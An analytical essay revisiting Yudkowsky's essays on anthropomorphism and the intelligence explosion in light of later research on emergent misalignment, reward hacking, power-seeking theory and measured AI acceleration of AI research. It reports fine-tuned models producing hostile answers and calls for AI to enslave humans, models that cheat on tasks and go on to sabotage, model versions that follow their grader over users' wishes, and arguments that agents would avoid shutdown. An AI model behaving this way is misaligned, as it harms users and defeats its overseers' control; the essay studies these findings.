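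Yudkowsky's point about psychology holds despite his mistakes about the beetles, and later research on cannibalism supports it. SciTechDaily quotes the biologist Volker Rudolf as saying that generations of biologists found human cannibalism so repellent that they dismissed it in every species as a freak of nature. Researchers have now documented it in well over 1,000 species. In 2010 Rudolf and Mike Boots predicted from theory that cannibalism would decline when animals mostly met their own siblings. They later tested this on moth caterpillars by making the food stickier, which kept the caterpillars near their families, and the caterpillars evolved to be less cannibalistic within ten generations. Although the outcome was pleasant, they had predicted it by asking which families would leave more offspring.

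### The student who expected the computer to understand

People can make a similar mistake about the computers they program. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky retells a tutor's story about a beginner whose program always printed zeros. The program asked for the number of apples and carrots and the price of each, printed the totals, and only then calculated them. The calculations were also in the wrong order, because the program added the cost of the apples to the cost of the carrots before working out either. When the tutor pointed out that a program can't print results it hasn't computed, the student replied that the right solution was logical and the computer should reorder the instructions.

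The student imagined a listener inside the machine who would read the program, see what he meant and fill in the rest. Yudkowsky thinks people imagine the same listener when they hear about Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. They object that an AI able to change its own code would remove any constraints its makers had put there. Yudkowsky replies that the program making the decisions is the AI, so there is no separate AI to read its values and resent them. If it decides to remove a constraint, the reason must lie in how the AI was made or in what it has since taken in.

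This also rules out the more comforting belief that a clever enough AI would see what its makers really wanted. Yudkowsky imagines someone who builds a very fast computer and types "Make whatever chess moves you think are best." In 2008, nothing would have happened. He concludes that programmers have to understand chess-playing thought and build the whole player from scratch. The program can then choose its own moves. Deep Blue found moves its programmers could not have found, but only because of the code they wrote.

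### What changes when a model learns from human writing

Today anyone can type that sentence into a chatbot and usually get a reasonable chess move. A language model will also put the student's program in the right order and may explain the mistake.

This result affects the essay's two claims differently. One claim, that everything a program does has causes in its code and in the data it receives, remains true. The model can fix the student's program because its developers trained it on a vast amount of writing, including many programs with their lines in the right order. The original program still prints zeros when compiled with a standard Pascal compiler, which has no such training.

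The other claim, that programmers must understand each ability and build it themselves, has turned out to be false. Adam Karvonen showed this on a small scale in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained a model only to predict the next character in records of chess games. It learned to play, and he could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, although he never gave it a description of the board.

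An undated forum post, *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, argued that machine learning had undermined the essay because developers no longer fully understood what they made. Several replies defended Yudkowsky. One commenter said that a program with learned settings still does exactly what its code and settings determine, but that people understand it even less than an ordinary program. Another asked how anyone would teach a machine good values by example, since something has to mark the examples as good or bad, and building a reliable marker is as hard as the original problem. Both replies are right, and they make the causal claim less reassuring than it may sound, because developers may not know what they have trained an AI to do, even though its decisions come from that training.

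It is less clear how far the warning against empathic inference applies to a language model. Yudkowsky writes that the biologists went wrong because their sense of beauty and natural selection had "no principled reason for their outputs to correlate". There is such a reason with a language model, because its developers trained it to produce what people write. But Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what many different people will write is a different task from being one of them, and that a system that does it well need not work as they do. That is a good reason not to assume the model has a human mind, but its behavior may still be humanlike in many situations.

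Some experiments suggest that it is, including in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives users insecure code without warning them. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect almost disappeared, although the code was the same.

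A human reader would draw the same distinction, since someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and helping with a class exercise doesn't suggest that. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a possible mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A pattern of internal activity that was strong when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters also helped cause the hostile answers.

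Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior did not appear.

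Empathic inference fits these results well, but it is easier to apply after seeing them than before. It also does not explain why a model would give one hostile answer in five and polite answers otherwise.

Other training can make a model more likely to do whatever earns a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

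People also want to please examiners, so this result doesn't reveal an alien mind, but it does change how to predict the model. Someone who asks what a helpful person would do may predict the early versions correctly but not the later ones. For the later versions, it is better to ask which behavior the grader rewarded, much as a biologist asks which genes left more copies. The evidence comes from one training run, and it doesn't show how strong the effect is in models that have had safety training.

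### Is the fear of power-seeking AI anthropomorphic too?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that the people who worry about AI are the ones anthropomorphizing it, because they project the psychology of a dominant male onto intelligence. Humans want power, he says, because they evolved by competing with each other. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal, so a designed machine could be brilliant without wanting to rule anyone.

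Yudkowsky agrees with most of Pinker's argument. The claim that intelligence doesn't determine goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, and a robot that seizes power out of resentment is, in Yudkowsky's phrase, a human in a funny suit. But the usual reply to Pinker doesn't assume that an AI would want power for its own sake. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. A chess program with no desire for power still takes its opponent's queen, because an extra queen usually helps it win.

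Suppose an agent has two choices. One leads to a single final outcome, such as being switched off, and the other keeps nine other outcomes available. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the ten outcomes, it has a nine in ten chance of preferring the second choice. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

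The calculation avoids the biologists' mistake because it doesn't depend on what a person would want. But it applies to systems that choose the best possible action for their goals, and it treats all goals as equally likely. Training doesn't produce goals at random, and a system that cares only about finishing a short task has little use for more resources. The calculation therefore shows that power-seeking doesn't require a humanlike drive, but not that any particular AI will seek power.

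In his second objection, from *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker finds it absurd that an AI could be clever enough to transform the world and still cause a disaster by misunderstanding a simple request. This was a fair criticism of stories in which a machine takes its instructions too literally, and language models have strengthened it because they usually understand what people mean. But understanding a request doesn't guarantee acting on it. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader had also been taught what their users or developers wanted.

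Language models also weaken Pinker's first objection. He is right that a machine with no evolutionary history has no inborn drive to dominate, but these models learn from the writing of people, who do compete for power, and some of that writing is about machines that take over the world. Betley's model produced text saying that AI should enslave people, even though the model did not evolve.

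## Does the history of optimization show that AI could improve itself explosively?

Power-seeking is most worrying in an AI far more capable than the people who oversee it. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks an AI could reach that level very quickly. He retells the history of life as a history of optimization, separating the object level (what an optimizer produces) from the meta level (the process that produces it).

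Natural selection was the first optimizer. Nobody designed it, and it works far more simply than a cat, which it took billions of years to produce. A cat's brain is also an optimizer because it learns, but everything it learns is lost when the cat dies. Animal brains, such as those of bees and beavers, were also specialized, so for most of history they had little effect compared with evolution. Humans, by contrast, can make an enormous range of things, and through speech and writing they preserve what earlier generations learned. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design.

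Yudkowsky mainly argues that the products of optimization have almost never changed the process that produced them. Genes evolve, but they rarely alter how selection works. He allows a few exceptions (cells, DNA and sexual recombination) and notes that biologists divide the history of life by them. Scientists likewise build on earlier science, but their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs given evidence, could not rebuild his brain to follow it.

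Yudkowsky calls the part that stays the same a protected level. An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would have no protected level that did any optimizing, because it could improve every part of itself that did that work. The laws of physics would still limit it.

### Folding the graph

Yudkowsky objects to forecasting AI by extending a graph of growth over time, because such a graph works only while the same optimizer runs in the background at a steady rate. He would instead plot the optimized product against the optimization power put in, and ask what happens when the product starts to supply that power. He calls this folding the graph in on itself.

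A calculation shows why the shape of the graph matters. Suppose progress depends on the total effort spent so far. In one case, outsiders supply effort at a constant rate. In the other, the product itself supplies the effort, so a product twice as good works twice as fast.

| Doubling the total effort | Constant effort from outside | Effort supplied by the product |
|---|---|---|
| makes the product 4 times as good | progress speeds up gradually | progress becomes infinite in a finite time |
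| makes the product 2 times as good | steady progress | exponential growth |
| makes the product 1.4 times as good | progress slows down | steady progress |

Feedback speeds up progress in every row, but only the first row leads to an explosion. Removing the protected level moves an AI from the middle column to the right-hand one but doesn't determine which row it is in. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his comparison with Earth's history is "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. He also acknowledges that beliefs he has not explained guided his choice of analogies.

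He also considers only two kinds of AI. One is too weak to improve itself significantly, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, and the other understands its whole design and keeps improving itself. He doesn't discuss an AI that can't do research alone but makes human researchers much faster, which is the kind that exists in 2026.

### Hanson's test

Hanson had been drawing the sort of graph that Yudkowsky objected to. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry. If another change of similar size came, the economy might double in a month or less.

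In his reply, *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, Hanson draws predictions from Yudkowsky's history and tests them. If changes at the meta level matter most, growth rates should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began. Cells, sex, writing and science should have caused smaller jumps, and everything else smaller ones still. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by roughly similar factors. Hanson also doubts that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops. He attributes the rise of industry more to networks of specialists, which needed a large economy, than to the scientific method.

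Yudkowsky answered in *Observing Optimization* that he had not meant to derive such predictions, and that growth also depends on what happens at the object level. This is reasonable, but it weakens his case, because if changes at the meta level don't reliably predict past jumps, history is poor evidence that the next such change will cause an enormous one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's larger disagreement was about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which firms would sell to each other and copy. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights, followed by self-improvement, could put a single AI far ahead of everyone else.

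### Is the meta level really protected?

Evolution changes its own methods more often than Yudkowsky's short list suggests. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, several populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and in at least one the rate later fell. Since mutation supplies the variants that selection works on, these bacteria altered the process that was shaping them. Yudkowsky could reply that they changed only the mutation rate and left the cycle of mutation and selection as it was.

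A commenter on the original post, *Optimization and the Singularity*, similarly objected that the brain does rewrite itself at a low level, out of reach of conscious thought. For example, some blind people learn to navigate by echoes, reading braille comes to use parts of the brain that normally handle sight, and London taxi drivers who memorize the city's streets develop a larger hippocampus. The same reply can also be made here, because learning changes the brain's connections without giving it a new way of learning.

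Both replies work, but they make protection a matter of degree, so an AI might gain influence over its own design gradually, without the sharp break Yudkowsky describes. The commenter also mentioned Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs mutate and compete. Such simulations tend to stop producing anything interesting, although they use variation and selection as nature does. An optimizer's results evidently depend on what it has to work with as well as on its method.

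### The argument from human ancestry

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that each equal step in intelligence might take exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answers that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and the steps toward human intelligence did not take exponentially longer.

He develops this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which replaces the folded graph with a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional mental work an AI gets back when it puts its mental work into making itself smarter. He has compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off fewer than one other on average and grows if it sets off more. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in overall plan, yet only humans have built a technological civilization.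 Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that returns had not fallen sharply by the time humans evolved.

The fossil record counts against the strongest form of the objection. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in volume over about three million years, with no sign that each addition took exponentially longer. But volume isn't intelligence, and without a unit of intelligence nobody can say which steps were equal. Any species able to ask the question will also find a run of successful steps in its past, whatever the usual returns are. And since evolution built our brains from outside, the record is better evidence about the left-hand column, which shows results under constant effort, than about minds beyond the human level that improve themselves. It would be a coincidence if returns collapsed exactly at that level, but a fall below the first row of the table would be enough to prevent an explosion.

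### Bostrom's formula and Thorstad's objection

Bostrom expressed the same question as a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Here "optimization power" means the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, whether from its makers or from the system itself, and is not measured in bits. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

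Bostrom considers the case where a constant effort doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. The system then gains more each year from the same effort, so recalcitrance must be inversely proportional to its intelligence. Now suppose the system takes over the design work, starting at its makers' level of effort and contributing more as it improves. The first doubling takes 13 months, the second takes six and a half, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. In this model, intelligence becomes infinite after 26 months. Real limits would prevent that, but a great deal could happen before the system reached them.

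The case for explosive self-improvement depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falling. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that such growth assumptions lack support. According to *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, he objects that Bostrom's 18-month doubling comes from hardware and software trends, but intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

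Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks, because density grew roughly a million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold. If every gain in density had produced an equal gain in research effort, progress in chip design would have been explosive.

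A chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much research, so Thorstad's point about hardware and intelligence is the more important one. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has tended to add roughly the same number of rating points. But whether this counts as slow growth depends on the scale, since each fixed gain in rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. A better test, which would not depend on the scale, would measure how much faster a more capable AI makes the research that produces its successor.

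### Does cleverness bring power?

Yudkowsky returned to his view of intelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They divide intelligence into predicting, which is guessing what one will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Steering is what Yudkowsky called "optimization" in 2008. The book's main argument requires only that an AI become much better than people at both, whether by rewriting itself or through ordinary training.

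A common objection is that society doesn't work this way. The cleverest people rarely run countries or companies, and the people who do run them depend on others who trust them, obey them or owe them something. Maciej Cegłowski made this argument humorously in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, saying that Einstein's intellect would not have helped him get an unwilling cat into a carrier.

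Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of objection in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). He argued that charisma and guns are also products of the brain, though people talk as if they weren't. Winning someone's trust takes prediction and steering, and human minds invented money, weapons and governments.

This reply works well for humanity as a whole but less well for a single newcomer. Our species gained its power over many generations, through the cooperation of very large numbers of people. A new AI would face people who already control the bank accounts and power stations and can refuse to hand them over, though they may not refuse. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. The company gave Claude that work, so Claude did not have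 to outwit anyone to get it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so AI companies have so far handed over much more of the labor than of the authority to make decisions.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that AI helps with AI research, that better AI then helps more, and that the process can sustain itself without people. Evidence that AI helps with AI research is not evidence for the other two claims.

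Even the first was doubtful in early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer tools seemed to be speeding programmers up, but that the trial had become less reliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

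The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

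Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio calls the report commissioned and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, though according to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up beginning with the reasoning models of 2024, but likewise warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

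When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This difference is relevant to Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky, because a company that kept improving faster than its rivals would eventually be far ahead of them. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the difference doesn't establish that one company is improving faster than the rest.

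Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than doubling the pace of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growing compute, so doubling its pace would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, and only labor speeds up, then doubling the output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve.

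The match is less impressive than it seems, because programmers in METR's trial judged their own speed badly. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, based on the eightfold rise in code merged per person there. That is compatible with a factor of ten but falls well short of confirming it.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

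Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, has been tripling roughly every year. As far as anyone can tell, research effort has been growing at the same rate. An acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if doubling efficiency makes AI good enough to at least double research effort.

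Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. To sustain an acceleration, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points multiply productivity by about 1.5, which speeds up research but not enough to keep it accelerating.

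The paper predates METR's assessment, and its authors already thought the return was rising. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's compute and staff kept growing while METR measured its progress. A company can double its pace and still depend on more chips and people every year.

The need to run experiments may also limit the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Having ten times as many ideas helps much less if researchers can test only twice as many. Uneven progress can have a similar effect. If two stages of training use equal amounts of compute, and AI eliminates almost all the compute needed for one of them, the total only halves, and further work on that stage saves almost nothing more. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program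 that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and then progress stalls until AI can help with the rest.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, but still finds METR's conclusion convincing. Mowshowitz thinks AI could fully automate AI research within about a year if current trends continue.

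AI in 2026 is not yet the self-rewriting optimizer that Yudkowsky's essay describes. METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". But the meta level is no longer fully protected, because Claude writes code that helps build its successors.

An experiment could show how much limited compute slows the process. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also propose using AI workers in place of some of the people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers or twice the compute.
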